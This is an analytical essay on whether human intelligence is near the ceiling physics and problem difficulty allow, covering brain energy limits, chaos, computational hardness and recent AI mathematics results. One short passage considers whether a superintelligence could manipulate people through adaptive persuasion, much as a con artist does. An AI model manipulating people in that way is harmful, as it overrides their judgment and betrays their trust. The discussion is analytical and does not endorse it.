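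Faisal, White and Laughlin modelled axons mathematically to see how much this matters. *Axon size matters*, a journal summary of their work, explains that false pulses become exponentially more frequent as an axon gets thinner. Later simulations of individual channels, reported in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007), showed that axons wider than 0.5 micrometres conduct reliably. Laughlin told Fox that axons become impossibly noisy at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, while *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* cites his group's lower limit as 0.08 to 0.1. Either way, there is little room for axons to get thinner. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

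In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick argue in a similar way that the sizes of axons, blood vessels and dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) together limit how much information a brain can store and process.

All this is good evidence that some parts of the brain are near a limit, but weaker evidence that brains as a whole are, because evolution has overcome such limits before. In most mammals, species with bigger brains have bigger neurons, but in primates neuron size hardly changes. A primate with twice the brain mass of another has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent with twice the brain mass of another has only 60 per cent more. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, against our 1.4, so a biologist who had studied only rodents might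 have concluded that a human-level brain was impossible.

Fox describes a 2009 brain-imaging study in which people with more direct connections between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. If those connections cause the higher IQs, the typical human brain is not wired as well for thinking as a human brain can be. Laughlin himself doubts that brain function has any hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

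### What evolution can and can't tell us

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and intelligence takes a lot of energy. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of our weight and uses about 20 per cent of our energy. *From fossils to mind* puts the share at over 60 per cent in children whose neurons are forming connections fastest. A larger head also makes birth more dangerous. We should therefore expect evolution to stop enlarging the brain once a little more intelligence would mean fewer descendants overall. Two fairly late human species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, had less than half our brain mass, so the benefits of a big brain evidently did not always outweigh the drawbacks.

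This explains why we are not smarter, but it does not show that we are near a maximum. The point at which human intelligence stopped increasing depended on how hard food was to find and how wide the pelvis could be, and neither determines how well a mind could think if it did not have to find its own food.

A better argument for the near-maximum claim is that very different animals seem to have evolved the same design. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages converge like this, there is usually little room left for improvement.

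It may mean that brains made of neurons have little room left to improve. All of these animals have the same slow neurons, and evolution cannot start again with different parts. A neuron fires at most about a thousand times a second, so an animal that has to react quickly can't use a method that needs many thousands of steps in a row. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argues that if the best image-processing algorithm took 1,000 sequential steps per image, evolution would probably never have found it.

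The philosophical version of the evolutionary case is more ambitious. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an article from 2024 in Philosophy Now, argues that natural intelligence meets two ceilings:

1. Among animals without language, cleverer individuals are better at cheating one another. Groups of clever animals therefore have to stay small, which keeps intelligence low.
2. Very rarely, a species acquires language and complex thought, and culture then holds its groups together. From that point, Miles thinks, natural selection has nothing left to work on, so the species gets no smarter.

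He infers that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of around 100, however old their civilisation.

The second ceiling is doubtful. Culture changes which traits help people to have surviving children, but selection continues as long as some people have more surviving children than others and the relevant traits are partly heritable. Even if Miles were right, his argument would count against the near-maximum claim, because a species that stops getting smarter as soon as it has culture stops at roughly the lowest level of intelligence that can support culture. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* similarly describes humans as the dumbest possible species that can still coordinate and accumulate technology.

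Miles restricts the claim to what the universe can reach "naturally". He ends the article by warning about artificial general intelligence, which he fears could have our cleverness without our compassion.

### The brain as a 20-watt computer

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues quantitatively that the laws of physics prevent any practical computer from being much more energy-efficient than the brain.

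His starting point is a result due to the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit means taking a memory element that could be in either of two states and leaving it in one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible microscopic states fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The least possible heat is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 K, this comes to 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it could pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures every second.

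We can compare this with what the brain seems to do. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, suggested synapse operations per second as a natural unit for the brain's computing power. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain performs about 10^14 of these operations per second. At that rate, each operation uses enough energy to erase 70 million bits.

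The brain is closer to the physical limit on efficiency than it first appears. The estimate that it is 70 million times less efficient than physics allows assumes that a synaptic operation only erases one bit, but it does more than that. Cannell adds three other factors that narrow the gap.

**Reliability.** A bit stored with only the Landauer energy, about 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules), is useless because heat would flip it about half the time. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place, so errors quickly become rarer as E increases. The error rate is around one in a hundred at 0.1 eV and below one in 10^16 at 1 eV.

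**Precision.** A synapse in effect multiplies the incoming signal by its own strength. Cannell thinks the more precise synapses do this to about eight bits, or one part in 256. A synapse uses many charged particles to do this. The relative error with N independent particles is about 1/√N, so a precision of one part in 256 requires about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's own figure is about 100,000.

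The brain also needs energy to send signals along its axons and dendrites. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiny segments, each of which uses energy to pass a bit along, and estimates that reliable signalling through all the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt.

At 20 watts and 10^14 operations a second, the brain uses about 1.2 million eV per operation. The table compares this with four possible minimums. For the multiplication, it uses 6,000 eV, the value that DaemonicSigil, a critic of Cannell, attributes to him.

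| What one operation has to pay for | Minimum energy (eV) | Brain's use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 0.02 | 70 million |
| Handling one bit reliably | 1 | 1.2 million |
| An eight-bit analogue multiplication | 6,000 | 200 |
| The multiplication plus 1 watt of wiring | 68,000 | 18 |

Cannell assumes that the brain uses 10 watts for computing, which would halve every figure in the last column. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. As a cross-check, he notes that a 2021 graphics chip had a raw computing rate similar to the brain's but used about 30 times as much power, and that the chip was within a factor of 10 to 100 of its own limits.

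### The replies to Cannell

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, a figure close to the one in the second row of the table. His disagreement with Cannell is mostly about which row gives the real minimum.

In a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Yudkowsky points out that each pulse arriving at a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules and moves thousands of ions that the cell must then pump back. He doubts that such a process could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the best possible. Cannell answers that the large number of particles provides the precision, and that a synapse also has to store its strength and adjust it during learning. Yudkowsky is not persuaded that this work requires so much redundancy. Physicists interviewed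 by the foundation Open Philanthropy had similar doubts. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020), and David Wolpert expects the complicated machinery that moves a single bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical best (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that physics imposes none of Cannell's three extra costs:

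- A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a well-designed device could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit.
- Nothing forces a computer to multiply with crowds of particles. The minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 eV.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

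Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, as brains and today's chips do. Reversible computers, which would recover that energy, might never be practical at room temperature because they are slow, bulky and let errors build up. He agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. Gietelink Oldenziel sided with him on this point because the original post had stated the restriction clearly.

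The wiring figure is also open to dispute for conventional chips. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argues that it reflects engineers' choice to run wires at the same voltage as transistors, which is much simpler than using two voltages. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a signal reliably at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose roughly (500/0.7)², or about 500,000, times more energy than they need to. Byrnes lists several devices that could bridge the two voltages, some of which exist as laboratory demonstrations, but he does not expect them in commercial chips any time soon.

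The near-maximum claim covers every mind that physics allows, so the relevant limits are those DaemonicSigil describes, and the brain is very far from them. Cannell may well be right, though, about the computers people will build in the next decade or two.

### Minds with a bigger budget

Cannell concludes that the brain is close to the best trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a computer that runs on 10 watts. Even if he is right about everything, and no practical computer can do the brain's work on much less power, his conclusion doesn't cover a computer that runs on 10 megawatts.

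One of the constraints Carlsmith had in mind is that the brain had to run on the food a person could find. Machines don't have this constraint. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. If its hardware were 1,000 times less efficient than neurons, it could still run the equivalent of 5,000 brains. The electricity is not a serious expense either. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes makes the same comparison in the prize thread and notes that the bill would be well below his local minimum wage.

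As with the lorry and the ship, efficiency does not determine performance. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* notes that birds fly very efficiently on the calories they use, but a plane burning cheap jet fuel gets from New York to London much faster.

Brains look furthest from the limit in speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, over a million times faster. Computer clocks also tick about a million times faster than neurons fire. Cannell thinks the brain is slow because running faster takes more power. He estimates that a brain-like computer would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than a brain and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster, and that a brain-sized computer running at the higher speed would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

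The 10-kilowatt machine looks much more feasible. Signals at half the speed of light cover 150 metres in a millionth of a second, so the machine could be as large as a room, with plenty of space for cooling. Longer wires would use more power, but the machine would do almost three years' thinking in a day.

Nobody has built such a computer, and Cannell is right that a fast clock does not make thought fast on ordinary chips. When he wrote, one graphics chip could do about as many operations a second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A network as large as the brain would have to be spread over about 1,000 chips, which could then run around 1,000 copies of it at human speed. This is a reason to doubt that such hardware could run a single very fast mind, but 1,000 tireless copies of an expert, each using about a kilowatt, would be a good start on a collective superintelligence.

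Even minds made of neurons could exceed human intelligence. Byrnes imagines brains grown in vats, each far larger than a person could carry, with refrigerated coolant instead of warm blood. Cannell objects that they would take too long to train. Training time matters for forecasts, but a mind that took fifty years to train could still be a superintelligence.

Cannell himself does not accept the near-maximum claim. When a critic under DaemonicSigil's post took him to be arguing that AI can't go far beyond humans because humans are near the cap, he said he certainly did not believe that. He argues against foom, and expects smooth but "crazy transformative" progress, with something like a singularity around 2048.

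The biology supports a more modest claim, that evolution would have trouble making a human brain much better with the same kind of cells, the same skull and the same diet, and that engineers will have trouble matching a brain on 20 watts. A defender of the near-maximum claim could still argue that more tissue and energy would add little, since the cow gains nothing from its extra tissue. But Roth told Fox that across species intelligence closely tracks the number of neurons in the cortex together with the speed at which they work, and a machine could have far more of both. The relation is only approximate. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the part of the cortex most involved in complex thought, while humans have about 20 billion. The relation also may not hold for minds beyond the range of existing animals. Still, it shows no sign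 of levelling off at humans, so the sceptic needs some other reason why extra thinking would stop helping.

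## Do real problems leave room for much greater intelligence?

A sceptic can grant that physics allows far more powerful minds and still deny that they would achieve much more than we do. On this view, the problems themselves limit what extra intelligence can achieve, because people already solve some of them perfectly and others are beyond any possible mind.

Jeffrey Heninger developed the second half of this idea in a series of articles for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at noughts and crosses. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Chess lies in between, because it is possible to play much better than humans do, and machines have outplayed the best humans since 1997. The near-maximum claim would be true for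 practical purposes if most important problems were like noughts and crosses or pinball, and false if many were like chess.

### Games and perfect play

Skill at noughts and crosses has a ceiling because the game is finite and involves no luck. We can work backwards from the finished games and label every position as a win, a loss or a draw with best play. The same method would work for chess in principle, but chess has far too many positions. Computers have done it for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some of those are wins that take more than 500 perfect moves, which no human could find unaided.

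Nobody has proved how a full game of chess would end with perfect play, though most experts expect a draw. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey writes that the best chess programs have levelled off at an Elo rating above 3,500, while top humans seem to be stuck around 3,000. His figures are rough, and the human one is too high, since the record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2,882. Even on Howey's numbers, the best human would score only about 5 per cent of the points against the best program.

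The levelling off may be a real ceiling, but it doesn't tell us how close the programs are to perfection. If perfect play leads to a draw, even a perfect player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake. A perfect player that beat today's best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest would score 55 per cent, a lead of just 35 rating points. Howey himself expects machines to hit a limit at "some multiple beyond us". So chess supports the idea that tasks have ceilings, but people studied the game for centuries and were still far below this one.

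### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Pinball is a better example for the sceptic because it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how this happens on an idealised table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

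1. The disk is curved, so the balls strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R.
2. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by at least 2d/R.
3. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is five times the original distance.

After N bounces the gap has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. If it starts at 10^−10 metres, roughly the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. One ball could then hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width.

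The number 12 is probably too low. For an 80-gram ball, a rough calculation puts the limit set by the uncertainty principle at a little over 20 bounces, though heat and the roughness of the surfaces would interfere sooner. But this correction supports Heninger's broader argument, since gaining those ten extra bounces requires placing the ball about ten million times more precisely.

The same thing happens in any system whose errors double at a steady rate. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is e₀ × 2^(t/T). Let E be the error at which a forecast becomes useless. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

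t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

Halving the initial error therefore adds only one doubling time to the horizon. A thousandfold improvement adds about ten, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. If errors in weather forecasts double every 1.5 days, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds about 15 days to the horizon, and adding two months would take a trillionfold improvement. The assumed doubling time is reasonable, since *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models.

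A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model of the atmosphere and get more information from the same measurements. Both would reduce the error, but the logarithm applies to those gains too.

Even this rule may overstate how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to continental pressure systems, and errors in the small ones grow fastest. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect. As a result, each further reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving adds 1.5 days, the next 0.75, the next 0.375, and so on, the total gain never exceeds three days, however good the measurements become.

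### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The figure comes from a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model, in which errors doubled every five days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) review later estimates, which mostly fall between 15 and 23 days, and argue that the limit is much longer.

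Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, with 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the estimated starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analyses, but they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argued that if such starting states exist, the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales.

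Nobody could use this method to make a real forecast, because it requires knowing the future weather. It is also hard to tell what the adjustments corrected. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Many of the adjustments evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

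In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this on 36 starting dates. They left the starting states alone and tuned a small correction to GraphCast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got from tuning the starting states. Using a separate correction for each day reduced it by 87 per cent. A method this flexible may just be fitting the answer it has been shown. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit.

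Another reason for caution is that AI weather models do not seem to reproduce the butterfly effect at all. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they do not capture the rapid early growth of very small errors well. If the models leave out the process thought to set the limit, they are poor evidence of where it is. In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested instead that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the models lose little by leaving them out.

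Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that omit small, fast motions. They tested neural networks on a simple artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the explosive growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves forward an hour at a time.

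So a forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail and learning its average effect. Today's models learn from about 40 years of weather records, though an earlier estimate was that this kind of forecasting would need around 10^30 years. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the old estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day that resembles today, while neural networks learn general rules for how weather develops. This matters for the sceptic's argument because the limit applied to one method, much like the levelling-off that Chalmers described.

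Even a much more intelligent mind is unlikely to know whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) is right that some limits of this kind exist. It also notes that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not, which is why we can know that Paris will be warmer in July than in January. In messier systems, even the statistics can change unpredictably.

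### Problems too large to search

Some problems are hard even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose a planner faces n yes-or-no choices and can only find the best combination by checking every combination. There are 2^n of them, so each extra choice doubles the work. A thousandfold increase in computing power allows about ten more choices. A computer that could handle 50 choices could then handle about 60, and even a billionfold increase would only bring it to about 80.

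Many scheduling and planning problems seem to be like this in the worst case. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no method can solve every instance exactly without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger. This would follow from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. In the opinion piece *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye points out that if the conjecture is true, it applies to every possible reasoner.

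That is correct, but it limits us less than it seems to, because the conjecture is about exact answers to the worst cases. Deutsch's example, the travelling salesman problem, is a standard hard problem. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The team succeeded because their methods could rule out enormous numbers of routes without checking them one by one.

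People who don't need the best route can solve even larger problems, since good heuristics (rules of thumb for searching) usually come within a few per cent of it. They can also choose an easier problem. An airline that cannot compute the perfect timetable can leave more slack between flights, which makes the timetable easier to plan and repair. Similarly, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can predict what every program will do, but programmers can write programs in a style that makes them easy to check.

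Hardness therefore mainly limits minds that are only faster. If a thousand times the computing power lets us solve problems with ten more variables, and a cleverer method lets us solve problems with thousands more, then the ability to find cleverer methods is very valuable. We would expect a quality superintelligence to be good at this. Despite his list of limits, Raye thinks intelligence could go far beyond ours.

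### Acting in a world nobody can predict

These limits apply to prediction and search, but an intelligent agent can also act. A person cannot predict which way a broom balanced on their palm will fall, but can keep it upright by moving their hand. The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts also gives small pushes large effects. If a deviation doubles every 1.5 days, it grows by about 59 per cent in a day, so an agent that corrects it daily only needs to make small corrections.

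Chaos also limits how well a system can be steered. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that a controller must be able to push the system in the same ways as the disturbances do, before the disturbances grow too large. A controller that is cut off from the system will soon be unable to steer it. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, controlling a person's behaviour exactly would take atom-sized interventions inside their head.

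AI Impacts infers that humans may be harder to manipulate than some people fear, since a superintelligence could not simulate someone and test arguments on the copy until one worked. This seems right about precise long-range plans. It is less reassuring about ordinary persuasion, because a con artist can watch how the victim reacts and adjust. He doesn't need to predict the victim's exact train of thought, since many different ones can lead the victim to sign the contract.

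Players can also avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it straight back, so they rarely depend on a long series of bounces. He still thinks the unpredictable motion limits skill. A commenter under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong objects that this doesn't follow, since Heninger's calculation is for a table with no player and doesn't show how well someone could play. I think the commenter is right, because a twelve-bounce limit on prediction doesn't hold back a player who never needs to predict three.

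Agents can also gather information they lack. Raye observes that a mind sealed in a room with all the data humanity has collected still couldn't tell some causes from effects, because that requires experiments. Experiments take time and money, which is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could work out everything in an afternoon. But a mind that chose better experiments would learn faster than we do.

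AI Impacts discusses a more careful argument for low ceilings, made by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They claim that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term goals depend on simple heuristics. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company.

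AI Impacts replies that finding good heuristics is difficult, and that the Swedish data have another explanation. If leaders also need charisma, selecting for charisma will lower their average on everything else. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but does not think it reduces the benefit to nearly zero.

Even a small benefit can decide a contest, because the result depends on how the two sides compare. In a game that is mostly luck, suppose the better player wins 55 per cent of the rounds. The difference is barely noticeable in a single round, but over 1,000 independent rounds the better player will come out ahead about 99.9 per cent of the time. This overstates the advantage in some real conflicts, because businesses and armies do not always get that many independent rounds, and one early disaster can end the contest. Still, one side can nearly always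 win even if there is a limit to how well anyone can perform.

### Forecasting human affairs

Judgmental forecasting, in which people put probabilities on events such as elections and wars, is a useful test because it combines skill with a lot of chance. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

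p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. Suppose each of a set of events has an 80 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80 per cent gets an expected score of 0.16, and one who says 70 per cent gets 0.17. The scores are close, but the first forecaster can still profit by betting at the second's odds. A ticket that costs $70 and returns $100 if the event happens is worth $80 on average, which gives an average profit of 14 per cent per bet.

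The floor of 0.16 is not fixed either. The 80 per cent is what someone can conclude from certain evidence. A mind that noticed more in the same evidence might divide those events into some that were 95 per cent likely and others that were much less likely, which would lower its best expected score. Chaos guarantees some floor, but nobody knows where it is for questions about politics or war.

For this reason, an AI system that only matched the best human forecasters would not show that humans had reached a ceiling. The system might have learned from the same news reports as the forecasters and copied their habits of thought. Stronger evidence would be a series of quite different systems, with more computing power and better data, that all stopped improving at about the human level. If scores kept improving past that level, humans would not have been at the ceiling. The sceptic is most likely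 to be right about questions on the distant future, because errors have the most time to grow, but those questions also take the longest to resolve.

### Chaos in the world and chaos in a mind

These results don't support the instability claim. Chaos in the weather limits every forecaster, and it doesn't increase with the forecaster's intelligence. The instability claim is about chaos inside a mind, which would have to increase with intelligence until the mind stopped working properly.

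Internal chaos does occur. AI Impacts reviews experiments in which single neurons, small networks and sense organs behave chaotically, and small differences often grow within a second. Artificial minds can be chaotic too. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the chaotic dynamics of neural networks amplify such differences until they change what a model writes.

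But a mind can be chaotic and still work. In rabbits, the neurons that process smell normally fire chaotically, and when the animal meets a smell it has learned, they settle into a regular rhythm specific to that smell. AI Impacts suggests that the chaos helps the rabbit store many smells and recall them quickly. Unpredictability is also harmless when a language model words a correct proof differently each time. A defender of the instability claim needs to show that greater intelligence brings chaos that affects a mind's conclusions or the goals it pursues.

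## Have AI systems already passed the human maximum?

The most direct test of the near-maximum claim is to compare AI systems with the best humans. No AI system yet greatly outperforms them in virtually all cognitive domains, so nothing has refuted the claim outright. But a large AI lead in one domain shows that humans were not near the maximum there, and each additional domain with such a lead makes it less plausible that they are near the maximum in general.

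A result counts strongly against the claim if it meets three conditions. The comparison has to be with the best humans, because a machine that beats an average person might still be no better than an expert. The domain should be open-ended, so that no answer key or top score limits performance. And the lead should not come only from speed, low cost or recall, since a calculator can outperform everyone at long division without being a better thinker. This last condition matters mainly for claims about the quality of thought, since greater speed or large numbers of AI systems might also produce a superintelligence.

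Machines met the first condition in games long ago. Chess was an early case, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games. A defender of the near-maximum claim can therefore concede that machines outplay humans at these games without weakening the claim much.

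### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test because it has no end and mathematicians can still check the results. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, built a test called FrontierMath Tier 4 from research-level problems whose answers the problem-setters already knew. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports a score of 98 per cent, which it describes as the most the test can measure.

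Such a score shows only that the model can do what its examiners could do between them, because somebody wrote each problem and knew its answer. The model may be far better than they are or no better, and the test has no harder questions we could use to find out which. Probably no single mathematician could answer all the problems, because they come from many fields, so the model's lead over any one of them is in breadth.

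Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, and 652 of them were open in August 2026. Some are open only because few people have tried them, so the test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 problems that Bloom picked as both significant and difficult.

Epoch AI states each problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours of working time, $300 of computing and no internet access. It gets credit only for a complete Lean proof or disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models Epoch AI tested solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. The table combines both sets of attempts, but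 only the first counts towards the official score of 3 per cent.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, but none of the 172 attempts on the problems outside the table succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

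No human took the test, but a top mathematician with 72 hours for each problem would very probably have scored zero, since nobody who had worked on these problems had solved them. The model's score of three per cent understates what it can do, because it has to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. When an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

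Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Bloom estimates that AI systems had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before August.

Simple recall doesn't explain Astra's solutions, because the models in Epoch AI's test have published knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes an earlier episode that recall did explain. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and Bloom pointed out that the model had only found published solutions that he had missed.

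### OpenAI's manuscripts and how far people have checked them

The release containing solutions to many of the Erdős problems appeared on 6 October 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the resulting 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, about one problem in eleven led to a result the company thought worth publishing. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

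The figure of 4,000 is useful because a list of successes means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI had left that number out of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticised the omission.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. The others depend on human checking, which has only begun. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct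 or fixable, but also expects errors, some of them possibly serious.

For a Lean proof, the computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement is the problem people wanted solved, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the August results. This mattered for two of OpenAI's best-known claims.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI says its model found the solution in about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the written paper.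 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

The October announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The prize problem asks for proofs that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first and gave its material to a committee of five physicists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They set stronger tests, which the submission passed,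 but they also found that it did not properly credit earlier work. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes existence proofs of this weak kind. The model has probably proved a hard theorem, but it may not have solved half of the prize problem.

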